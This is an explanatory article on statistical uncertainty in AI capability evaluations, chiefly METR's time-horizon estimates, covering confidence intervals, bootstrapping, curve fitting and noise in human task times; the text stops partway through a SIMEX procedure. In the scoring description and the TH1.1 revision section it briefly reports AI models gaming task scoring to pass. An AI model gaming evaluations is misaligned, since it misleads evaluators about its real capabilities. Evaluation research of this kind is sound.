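# Measurement uncertainty in AI capability evaluations and its effect on high-stakes decisions

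## What does an evaluation score and its error bar tell you?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, usually with a set of tasks that the system either passes or fails. Companies, regulators and forecasters tend to quote the result as one figure, the headline number. That figure is an estimate from a limited set of tasks, and the same data are often compatible with much higher and much lower values.

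METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures them by their time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled human, that a system is expected to complete half the time. For example, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) drew attention to this range in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

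The interval is too wide to establish that Opus 4.6 doubled the record of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, although the 12-hour estimate alone would suggest that it did. The lower end is below GPT-5.2's estimate of roughly six hours, and the upper end is more than a week and a half of full-time work. The two ends are nearly four doublings apart, which is about two years of progress at the long-run pace that METR (2026) estimates, one doubling every six to seven months. In a remark that Lee quotes, David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

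### From tasks to a score

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation scores a model. Staff first connect the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its working loop. They then adjust the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks until the model can show what it is capable of, a process called elicitation. Next, they run the model six times independently on every task in a separate, larger set, limiting the time and the amount of text it may process in each run. Reviewers look for runs in which the model gamed the scoring and correct those results. Finally, METR fits a curve to the passes and failures, whereas most benchmark scores are simply the number of tasks passed divided by the number attempted.

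An evaluation score is a point estimate, the single best value computed from the data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar questions, so the true value is the score the system would get on the whole pool. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, also separates accuracy on the fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider pool, and the interval for the wider pool is wider. Accuracy on the wider pool is usually what matters, because a company choosing a programming assistant, for example, has no special interest in the particular bugs in a benchmark.

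The gap between the score and the true value has two parts. Sampling error comes from observing only some of the possible tasks and attempts. It can raise or lower the score, and it shrinks as the evaluator collects more data. Systematic error pushes the score in one direction, and adding more tasks does not reduce it.

The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error, or how much scores would vary if someone repeated the evaluation with fresh draws. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of such repetitions. With a hundred or more independent questions, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is a good approximation of this interval.

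### A worked example

Suppose a system answers 200 independent questions and gets 140 right. The point estimate is 70%. For pass-or-fail questions the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share passed and n the number of questions:

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a little over 6 points either way, so the 95% interval runs from about 64% to 76%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the interval's width takes four times as many questions.

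All this assumes that the questions are independent, and in many benchmarks they are not. Several questions may be about the same passage of text, or repeat one problem in different languages. A system that gets one of them right will tend to get the others right too, so each additional related question provides less information than an unrelated one would.

Suppose the 200 questions come in 40 groups of five, and the correlation between scores within a group is 0.5. A correlation of 0 would mean that questions in the same group are no more alike than questions from different groups, and 1 would mean that the model gets either all or none of the questions in a group right. Miller's correction adds a term to the variance (the square of the standard error) for every pair of questions that share a group. Each question shares its group with four others, and each of those adds half of the question's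 own variance, so the total variance is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large as it would be if the questions were independent. The standard error grows by a factor of √3, to 5.6 points, and the interval widens to about 59% to 81%. About 67 independent questions would give the same precision.

The effect of correcting for clustering depends on the benchmark. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that the correction tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage (from 0.44 to 1.34), and nearly doubled it on MGSM, a set of school maths problems translated into many languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose by only a tenth. METR's tasks are also clustered, with about 230 tasks in about 80 families (METR, 2026).

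### What 95% does not mean

The 95% is the chance, before the data are collected, that the procedure will produce a range that contains the true value. Once the data are in, the range is fixed and either contains the true value or doesn't. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* uses the term "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy" for the mistake of treating that 95% as the probability that a particular range contains the true value.

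So METR's interval does not mean that Opus 4.6's time horizon has a 95% chance of lying between 5 and 66 hours. To assign a probability like that, one must also judge how plausible each value was before seeing the data. Someone who knows that the previous leading model had a time horizon of about six hours may reasonably doubt 66 hours more than the interval alone would suggest.

If two unbiased, equally precise studies measure the same quantity, the first study's 95% interval will contain the second study's estimate only 83% of the time, according to *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings. The guide also warns against comparing two results by checking whether their intervals overlap, because the difference can be statistically significant even when they do. This warning applies directly to AI systems that have taken the same test. They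 tend to fail the same tasks, so the error in the difference between their scores is smaller than you would calculate from their separate intervals.

These mistakes are common even among people with training. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals read statistical results. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval, and only about 2% rejected all six. Experience made almost no difference. Critics later objected to the questionnaire, but surveys with different questions also found widespread misunderstanding.

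In AI evaluations, the most consequential misreading of the interval is probably to assume that it accounts for all error. The 95% figure is valid only if the assumptions behind the calculation hold, or, as Lytsy and colleagues put it, "in the absence of bias". Systematic error can shift the whole interval away from the true value.

### Where the variation comes from

Four things can change a score while the AI model stays the same: the evaluator's choice of tasks, random variation between repeated attempts, the test set-up, and the scoring.

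**Task choice.** *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which one system gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if each system always gave the same answer to the same question, drawing another 100 questions would typically move either score by about five, so a lead of two is not evidence that the second system is better. METR considers task choice the main source of uncertainty in its figures. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the Opus 4.6 estimate to something like eight or 20 hours. Using more tasks reduces this uncertainty. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, the upper end of the interval for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, fell from 4.4 times the point estimate to 2.3 times.

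**Repeated attempts.** An AI system can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each with the same setup on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests. The gap between an agent's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied when the researchers set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero.

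Rerunning the same tasks and averaging reduces this second kind of variation and leaves the first alone. Miller writes the variance of the average score as

(variance between tasks + variance between attempts ÷ K) ÷ n

where K is the number of attempts per task. As K grows, the attempts term vanishes and the task term stays. One of the agents in the SWE-bench experiment solved 34.4% of the problems on average. If the problems are independent, the formula for a single run gives a standard error of 2.1 points. Its runs varied with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and subtracting the one variance from the other leaves about 1.5 points for the choice of problems. A thousand reruns would not touch that part.

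METR's results for GPT-5 show why rerunning the same tasks has limited value. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, so more attempts would give METR new information only about the rest. Reruns are more useful for comparing two similar systems, because much the same tasks are hard for both and the effect of task choice largely cancels out. Wang found that in such comparisons the noise from attempts usually exceeds the noise from task choice.

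**Test set-up.** The scaffold alone can affect a score more than any of the differences above. Devstral-2, one of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, solved 63.5% of the problems with one scaffold and 34.9% with another. Computing resources can also change the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment that ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and varied only the memory and processing power. The most generous setting scored 6 points above the strictest. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mainly prevented crashes and had no clear effect on the score. Beyond that, the agent could use methods that needed more resources, which somewhat changed what the test measured. If the aim is to learn what the model can do with ample resources, the strict setting causes a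 systematic error, because it lowers the score on every rerun.

When an AI model marks the responses, the choice of that judge is a source of error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judge models mark 141 responses from a safety benchmark. Differences connected with the judges accounted for 73% of the variance in the result. Adding questions narrows the error bar but doesn't remove the bias from a lenient judge, so in Messing's simulations ordinary 95% intervals covered the true value less often as the number of questions grew. The problem is smaller for tests with an answer key. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Messing traced about 80% of the variance to the questions. Answer keys have their own faults, though. Lee estimates that around 6.5% of MMLU questions have errors, which rerunning the test will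 not correct.

### The bootstrap

The formulas above suit simple averages. For anything more complicated, such as METR's fitted curve, evaluators often use the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by redrawing the data at random. For the 200 questions of the worked example it goes like this:

1. Draw 200 results at random from the 200, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some results will turn up two or three times and others not at all.
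2. Compute the score of the new set. One draw might give 67%, the next 73%.
3. Repeat this a thousand times or more.
4. Sort the scores and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is a 95% interval, and the standard deviation of all the scores estimates the standard error.

*The use of bootstrap methods for analysing health-related quality of life outcomes* explains that each result has to be put back after it is picked, because otherwise every draw would hold the same results in a different order and have the same average.

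If the questions are independent, resampling them gives an interval close to the formula's 64% to 76%. If the questions come in groups, evaluators have to resample whole groups, which widens the interval. METR resamples task families first, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task.

The bootstrap only resamples existing results. When METR tested Opus 4.6, its suite had no task longer than 30 hours, so no resample could include one. If the set-up held a model back, or the scoring credited a faulty solution, the error carries over into the resamples. The bootstrap is also less reliable with very small samples, and *Robust statistical methods and the credibility movement of psychological science* identifies samples of fewer than 20 observations as risky. This is a concern when a handful of hard tasks decides the result.

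### Imprecise, or the wrong thing

A wide interval indicates an imprecise measurement, which can be improved by collecting more data of the same kind. That won't help if the test measures something other than the ability its users care about. Messing distinguishes these as problems of reliability and validity. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability people take it to measure, and no error bar computed from the test's own results can reveal a lack of it.

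METR's tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a program can check. Much paid work involves other people, unclear goals and years of background knowledge. METR warns that even an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. Adding a thousand similar tasks might narrow the range of 5 to 66 hours to a few hours, but an employer would still not know how well the system handles a client who changes the brief halfway through.

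## How is a time horizon calculated, and why is its interval so wide?

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 because ordinary benchmarks cannot compare systems of very different ability. A test that GPT-2, from 2019, could partly pass is far too easy for a 2025 model. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used human working time as a common scale. They timed people on a wide range of tasks and ran AI systems on the same tasks.

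The hours in a time horizon therefore measure task difficulty, and a 12-hour horizon does not mean the system works on its own for 12 hours. METR reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than a person on the tasks they complete.

### Tasks and human times

METR's first task suite, TH1, had 170 tasks, nearly all from three collections. HCAST supplied software tasks that take a person between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research engineering problems, each with a human time of eight hours. The third collection was 66 tasks of one to 30 seconds, which METR wrote so that the suite could measure even the oldest models.

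In one of the shortest tasks, the system picks out the shell script from four file names, which takes a person about three seconds. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, after working out the conversion rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a trading-strategy testing program run 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips.

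To measure how long tasks take humans, METR recruited professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, which gives less weight to an unusually slow person than an ordinary average would. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours (the square root of 2 × 8), while the ordinary average is five.

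The human completion times are uncertain because people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, and because METR's researchers had to estimate the times for 21 HCAST tasks. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that allowing for this uncertainty would widen the intervals by 14%.

### Fitting the curve

Kwa and colleagues ran each system about eight times on every task (METR now uses six runs) and recorded each run as a pass or a failure. On tasks with a graded score, a run passes if it reaches a threshold based on human performance. On RE-Bench, for example, the threshold is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

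They then fitted a curve to each system's results:

success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and "success" is the predicted chance that the system completes it. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that best match the system's passes and failures. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the predicted chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other parameter, β, is the steepness of the curve, so a larger β means that success drops faster as tasks get longer.

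The method comes from item response theory, which test designers use to place exam questions and students on one scale. Statisticians usually estimate a question's difficulty from the students' answers, but METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans. This assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount, but Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises as human time increases from 2 to 30 minutes.

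Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks. To keep large families from dominating the fit, Kwa and colleagues weight each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. In a family of nine, each task has a weight of one third, so the whole family counts as much as three unrelated tasks. This is a compromise between weighting all tasks equally, which would make the family count as nine, and weighting all families equally, which would make it count as one.

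The fitting procedure also includes regularisation, a small penalty that discourages extreme curves. Such details can change the estimates for the leading systems. In February 2026, the published estimate for Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, and the estimate is now about 12 hours.

### The arithmetic for Opus 4.6

The same curve gives the 80% horizon, the length of task at which the predicted success rate is 80%. The logistic function equals 0.8 when x = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4. Setting β(log h − log t) equal to ln 4 and solving for t gives

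80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Opus 4.6 has estimated time horizons of about 12 hours at 50% success and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%. The first is 10.3 times the second, so β = ln 4 ÷ ln 10.3, or about 0.6 in natural logarithms, which makes the curve fairly flat. In the original study, 80% horizons were only four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.8 to 1.

With β held at 0.6, the formula predicts these success rates for four possible values of the 50% horizon, including both ends of METR's interval:

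| Human time of the task | Horizon 5 h | Horizon 12 h | Horizon 24 h | Horizon 66 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 72% | 82% | 87% | 93% |
| 4 hours | 53% | 66% | 75% | 84% |
| 12 hours | 37% | 50% | 60% | 74% |
| 30 hours | 25% | 37% | 47% | 62% |

Doubling the horizon from 12 to 24 hours raises the predicted success rate on a 12-hour task only from 50% to 60%. An evaluator needs many tasks of about that length to detect such a small difference. With 20 independent tasks, the standard error of the success rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 11 percentage points, which is larger than the 10-point difference itself. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take 100 tasks.

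If the system passed half of the 20 tasks, the 95% interval for its success rate would run from about 28% to 72%. By the formula, a 28% success rate on 12-hour tasks means a horizon of 2.5 hours, and a 72% success rate means about 57 hours. This calculation is crude because it ignores every other task in the suite, but it shows that we should expect an interval roughly like METR's 5 to 66 hours from a few dozen long tasks.

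The flat curve makes this worse. If the curve were steeper, with β = 1, the same 22-point error would change the horizon by a factor of 2.6 in each direction, instead of nearly 5.

Because the curve has only two parameters, the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. Suppose a new model does as well as its predecessor on short tasks but solves more of the very hard ones. The extra successes flatten the fitted curve, which can then cross 80% at a shorter task length. The published 80% horizon may therefore fall even though the model has become no worse at anything. One of the original study's main authors acknowledges this problem in a note for METR and describes the 80% figure as something of an afterthought, included to check that the results were robust.

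### Computing the interval

METR calculates the 95% interval by bootstrapping, which means it resamples task families, tasks and attempts 10,000 times and refits the curve each time. Reproducing the whole analysis takes roughly 300,000 curve fits, which is one reason METR keeps the curve simple.

With about 80 families, a typical round leaves out more than a third of them and includes others two or three times. This has little effect on the estimated horizon if dozens of families have tasks near the limit of the system's ability. If only a few do, the estimate can change a lot when one of them is left out.

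The interval therefore reflects how much the estimate might have changed if METR had assembled another suite of the same kind. Rerunning the existing suite produces much less variation. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR describes running the TH1 tasks on two sets of testing software, Vivaria and Inspect. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes with one and 270 with the other, although both intervals ran from less than two hours to more than 20 hours. None of the five models compared had an estimate that changed by more than about 35%.

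### The published estimates

The table below shows METR's estimates for several leading systems and the suite used for each. The last two columns give the ratio between the estimate and each end of its interval. OpenAI developed GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic developed the other systems.

| System | Suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Estimate ÷ lower end | Upper end ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
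| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | TH1 | 56 min | 28 min to 1 h 34 min | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | TH1 | 1 h 54 min | 56 min to 3 h 35 min | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | TH1 | 2 h 18 min | 1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 | TH1.1 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1.1 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 1.9 | 2.3 |
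| Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1 | about 12 h | 5 to 66 h | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | TH1.1 | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | TH2 | about a working week | – | – | – |

METR originally reported the TH1 interval for Opus 4.5 as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The table uses a later calculation, whose endpoints differ slightly, probably only because the redraws are random.

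The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites the news site The Information and gives no interval. If a working week is taken as 40 hours, it falls within the intervals for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The single figure therefore doesn't establish how far GPT-6 Astra is ahead of them, especially since it comes from a different suite.

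For the systems with horizons under four hours, the interval runs from about half to about twice the estimate. For those with longer horizons, the lower end is still about half the estimate, but the upper end is as high as 5.5 times the estimate.

### Saturation and the upper end

The upper end of the interval moves away from the estimate because the suite is close to saturation, where systems pass nearly all tasks and the test no longer separates them. A task that a system is almost certain to pass provides very little information about the system's horizon. In a logistic model with a known slope, this information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the system's chance of passing the task. The product is 0.25 for a task with even odds and about 0.02 for one with a 98% chance of a pass. METR would need about 13 of these easier tasks to learn as much about the horizon as from one with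 even odds.

Most of the suite is now easy for the strongest systems. More than a third of the tasks in TH1.1 take a person less than four minutes, and Opus 4.6 passes about 98% of its attempts at them. These tasks helped METR estimate GPT-4's time horizon but contribute little to the estimate for Opus 4.6. For that estimate, the number of tasks that take a person about 12 hours matters far more than the total of 228.

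This affects the upper end of the interval more than the lower end. If the horizon of Opus 4.6 were really three hours, the model would fail most tasks of eight hours or more and many of the two-hour and four-hour tasks. METR has enough tasks in that range to rule out very low values. To rule out 66 hours in favour of 30, METR would need tasks that a system with a 66-hour horizon usually passes and a system with a 30-hour horizon usually fails. TH1.1 has no task longer than 30 hours, and only five that are estimated to take humans 16 hours or more.

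When a bootstrap round leaves out a few of the hardest tasks, the fitted curve is still above 50% at the longest task. The horizon is then extrapolated to where the curve would cross 50%, and no observed failures at those lengths limit the estimate. If a round includes too many hard tasks, the crossing moves to shorter lengths, where plenty of results constrain it.

Mythos Preview has a higher estimate than Opus 4.6, but the upper end of its interval is lower, at 55 hours against 66. Both upper ends are well beyond the longest task, so they depend heavily on the slopes of the fitted curves, which probably explains the reversal. The intervals therefore don't justify concluding that METR has ruled out 60 hours for Mythos Preview but not for Opus 4.6.

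When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it also added a notice: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is below that limit, but most of its interval is above it.

### From TH1 to TH2

METR has replaced its suite twice to keep up with more capable models. It released TH1.1 in January 2026, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53. The new tasks came from HCAST and had not been ready for the original study, but had since passed METR's quality checks. Most of the revisions and removals addressed confusing instructions, faulty scoring, or tasks that a system could pass by gaming the scoring.

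The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which helped lower the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5. Less than a month later, on 20 February, METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6. The upper end of the interval was again several times the estimate, because even the larger suite had few tasks near the new model's time horizon.

The estimates also depend on which tasks are in the suite. When METR changed its suite, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and its estimate for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes the changes mainly to the tasks and random noise, and less to its switch to the Inspect software. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

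METR notes that the new estimates generally fall within the old intervals. This supports the intervals less than it may seem to, because they describe the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks, and 155 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 come from TH1, some in revised form. With so much overlap, the estimates should have changed by much less than the intervals allow. Even so, the estimate for the GPT-4 version fell just below its old interval, which began at 4.0 minutes.

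TH2 followed on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used it to assess how well public models do the kinds of work that could speed up AI research. Faisal reports that the new suite includes tasks that take people far longer than those in the original, but that most of its human times are estimates. The longer tasks make it possible to measure longer horizons. But if the estimated human times are wrong, the new horizons will be wrong by a similar proportion, and the bootstrap interval will not reflect that error.

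### Too few tasks at the frontier

Critics have objected that a handful of tasks determines the results for the leading systems. For most of 2025 the best horizons were between one and four hours, and TH1 had only 14 tasks in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, passed roughly 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours but none at the six tasks of two to four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. These failures lowered the fitted curve, which crossed 50% at just under an hour. With a few more ordinary programming tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, the published horizon might have been noticeably longer.

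METR largely agrees. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. *Time Horizon 1.1* acknowledges that even the larger suite has relatively few tasks that the latest models cannot do. Joel Becker made a similar point when he told Lee how far a single task could have moved the Opus 4.6 estimate.

One of the original authors writes in the note that when METR publishes an interval, "we mean those error bars." The author had no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and thought it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best. The author considers the study's important result to be the long-run trend, not the horizon of any particular model.

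Adding long tasks would narrow the interval, but it would take many hours of skilled work. Suppose METR wanted 100 tasks of about 12 hours each, enough to bring the standard error down to 5 points, with three successful human attempts at each. If half of all attempts fail, as they did on HCAST and RE-Bench, and the failures take as long as the successes, this would require about 7,200 hours, nearly three times as many as people spent on all the tasks in the original study. The tasks would also have to be unrelated to each other, and a better model might come out before they were finished.

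METR has relied more on estimated times as its tasks have become longer, plausibly because of the cost of timing people. It had timed people on six of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in TH1, but on only five of the 31 in TH1.1. Using estimates makes it affordable to add tasks, which narrows the interval, but it ties the measurement less closely to how long people actually took.

### Why there is no 99% horizon

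A company that hands work to an AI system often needs the system to succeed far more than half the time. A METR author mentions tasks where automation is worthwhile only above a 98% success rate, because errors are costly or hard to spot. The formula gives a horizon for any success rate. At 99%, the horizon is h × (1/99)^(1/β), or about 20 seconds for Opus 4.6.

That number would mean very little, because it depends almost entirely on the assumption that the logistic curve keeps its shape far from the middle, where a rare failure can change the estimate a lot. Kwa and colleagues already considered their data too limited for a confident estimate at a 95% success rate.

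To measure a 99% horizon properly, METR would have to observe failures that happen once in a hundred tasks. If a system passes all of 20 independent tasks, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. It takes about 300 passes in a row to lower that limit to 1%. METR's author gives a matching requirement of around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of human time. TH1.1 has 228 tasks for the entire range from one second to 30 hours. METR explains that the tasks for a 99% horizon would also have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to time people doing them.

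The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were broken, so that no correct solution could pass, even a perfect system would score 98%. Its success rate would not reach 99% at any task length, and METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero for every model.

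## What errors does the published interval leave out?

METR's bootstrap resamples the tasks and the attempts, but every round fits the same type of curve and uses the same human times. The interval therefore leaves out any error from a wrongly shaped curve or inaccurate human times.

The published interval left out the regularisation mistake that METR corrected in March 2026. Alexander Barry found, in a note for METR that month, that the mistake had shifted the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and the 80% horizons of some earlier models by more. METR has since made the regularisation penalty so weak that it has no practical effect.

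Barry also changed other parts of the analysis, separately and in combination, to see how far the estimates would move.

### The shape of the curve

Barry fitted about a dozen alternative curves to the same passes and failures. For Opus 4.6, the highest estimate of the 50% horizon was about 1.5 times the lowest. METR's estimate of 12 hours is towards the high end of that range.

Part of the reason is that a logistic fit heavily penalizes failures on tasks it rates as easy. The penalty for each result is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the curve gave to that result. If the curve gives a system a 99.9% chance of completing a task and the system fails, the penalty is −ln 0.001, or 6.9. Near the horizon, where the curve gives the system about a 50% chance, the penalty for a failure is about 0.69, so one failure on a trivial task counts as much as ten failures there.

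A shallower curve can avoid these large penalties. It predicts more failures on short tasks and more successes on very long ones, which makes the 50% horizon too long and the 80% horizon too short. Failures on tasks of more than 30 hours would lower the far end of the curve, but TH1.1 has no such tasks.

One of Barry's alternatives lets the curve level off below 100% reliability, so a few failures on easy tasks no longer flatten it. This gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 11.2 hours. A Weibull curve, which statisticians use for the lifetimes of machines and patients, gives about the same horizon. Another alternative keeps the logistic curve but gives all systems the same slope, which lowers the estimate to about 8.4 hours.

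The shared slope deserves particular weight because it predicts better than METR's separate slopes. Barry found this by testing the curves on results left out of the fit. When Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison, the shared slope did better on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. It gives 8.4 hours, compared with the published 12 hours from separate slopes. Using a shared slope would still be a mistake if the newest systems really do fail more gradually as tasks get longer, but Barry's later tests suggest that errors in the human times can also make a curve look flat.

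Other choices had little effect on the estimates. Dropping the weights for task families, or leaving out the tasks that take one to 30 seconds, changed them by less than 10%.

### What "ten times longer" means

Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 systems on the 228 tasks of TH1.1 to test METR's assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a function f that the data can bend:

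log-odds of success = α − β × f(log t)

Here α is the system's ability, and β and f are the same for all systems. f is a monotone spline, a flexible curve that is made of smoothly joined pieces and can level off but never fall. METR had already tried fitting a separate spline to each system. These splines predicted no better than the simpler curves, but a shared spline can draw on the results of all 26 systems.

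Their second model also gives each task its own difficulty, which is the sum of a part shared across the task's family, a part specific to the task, and f(log t). This model is closer to ordinary item response theory than METR's method is.

To compare the models, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four of them and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every group. Both new models did better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For most individual systems, the data could not show a clear difference.

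The fitted f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. On average, a 20-minute task is hardly more difficult for these systems than a three-minute one. On METR's chart, the distance from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is the same as from 30 minutes to five hours, since both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that the first is a much smaller improvement. They find that a system with a four-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon have close success rates at every task length.

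Horizons in the flat stretch are also less precise. The 50% horizon is the human time at which f(log t) equals α/β. Where f is flat, a small error in estimated ability, α, moves that point a long way. If f rises at a fifth of its usual rate, an error in α that would normally change the horizon by a factor of 1.2 changes it by a factor of 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. Some of the new estimates for mid-range systems fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

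The different curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the flat stretch is no reason to revise the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. It does call for caution about longer tasks, because Nguyen and Fithian see no grounds for assuming that f stays straight beyond 30 hours. If f flattens again, a small improvement could raise a system's horizon from 50 to 500 hours. If it steepens, a large improvement could raise the horizon only slightly.

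They also found that their ability scores, once rescaled, almost exactly match METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996), and match them more closely than their own horizon estimates do. METR's method may therefore be measuring a general ability at software tasks and expressing it in minutes. If so, the published figures could rank systems well even where the number of minutes is wrong.

### Public and private tasks

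Some of METR's tasks are public, so developers may have trained on them, deliberately or by accident. When Barry kept only the private tasks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Memorised solutions could cause a drop like this, but Barry ran simple checks on the public RE-Bench problems and found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. The public tasks may just be easier for AI systems than private tasks of the same length. They may also have a disproportionate effect, since RE-Bench supplied half of TH1's 14 tasks of eight hours or more. METR's interval accounts for an unlucky mix of tasks but not for memorisation, which would raise the score in every resample that includes the public tasks.

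### Noise in the human times

Barry estimated how inexact METR's human times are by comparing different people's attempts at the same task, and by comparing estimates with measured times where METR had both. About 80% of times from a single successful attempt are within a factor of roughly three of the true value. For estimates the factor is about four, so a task estimated at 12 hours might take three hours or 48.

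Averaging several attempts reduces the error. On Barry's figures, the average of four successful attempts is within about 1.6 times the true value 80% of the time. But Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of the tasks in TH1.1 have no usable measurement and rely on an expert's estimate instead. The share is much higher among the long tasks that determine the newest horizons. Although she works at METR, Cotra (2026) gives this as one reason not to take the 12-hour figure literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

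Overestimates and underestimates of task time don't cancel out at the long end, because the tasks with the longest recorded times include a disproportionate number of overestimates. Some tasks recorded as 20 hours really take six, and when a system passes them, the fitted curve is too high at 20 hours. At the short end, some tasks recorded as half an hour really take several hours. Failures on those tasks make the system look unreliable at half-hour work and lower its 80% horizon.

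Barry first lowered every human time above eight hours to eight. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10–15%, but some stayed above eight hours, so large overestimates of the longest tasks cannot account for the long horizons. Raw results support this. Cotra reports that the suite had 19 software tasks with recorded times above eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. The cap does not correct overestimates below eight hours, such as a two-hour task recorded as six hours.

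### Correcting for the noise

To estimate the whole effect, Barry used simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX. Nobody can remove unknown errors from the recorded times, but it is easy to add more and see which way the results move. The method then extends that movement backwards, to the point where there would be no errors at all. It goes like this:

1. Decide how noisy the data already are. Barry used a lognormal error, which multiplies the true time by a random factor. On the scale of natural logarithms, its standard deviation is 1.05 for an estimated time and 0.78/√n for the average of n successful attempts. Barry treated the tasks of a few seconds as free of error.
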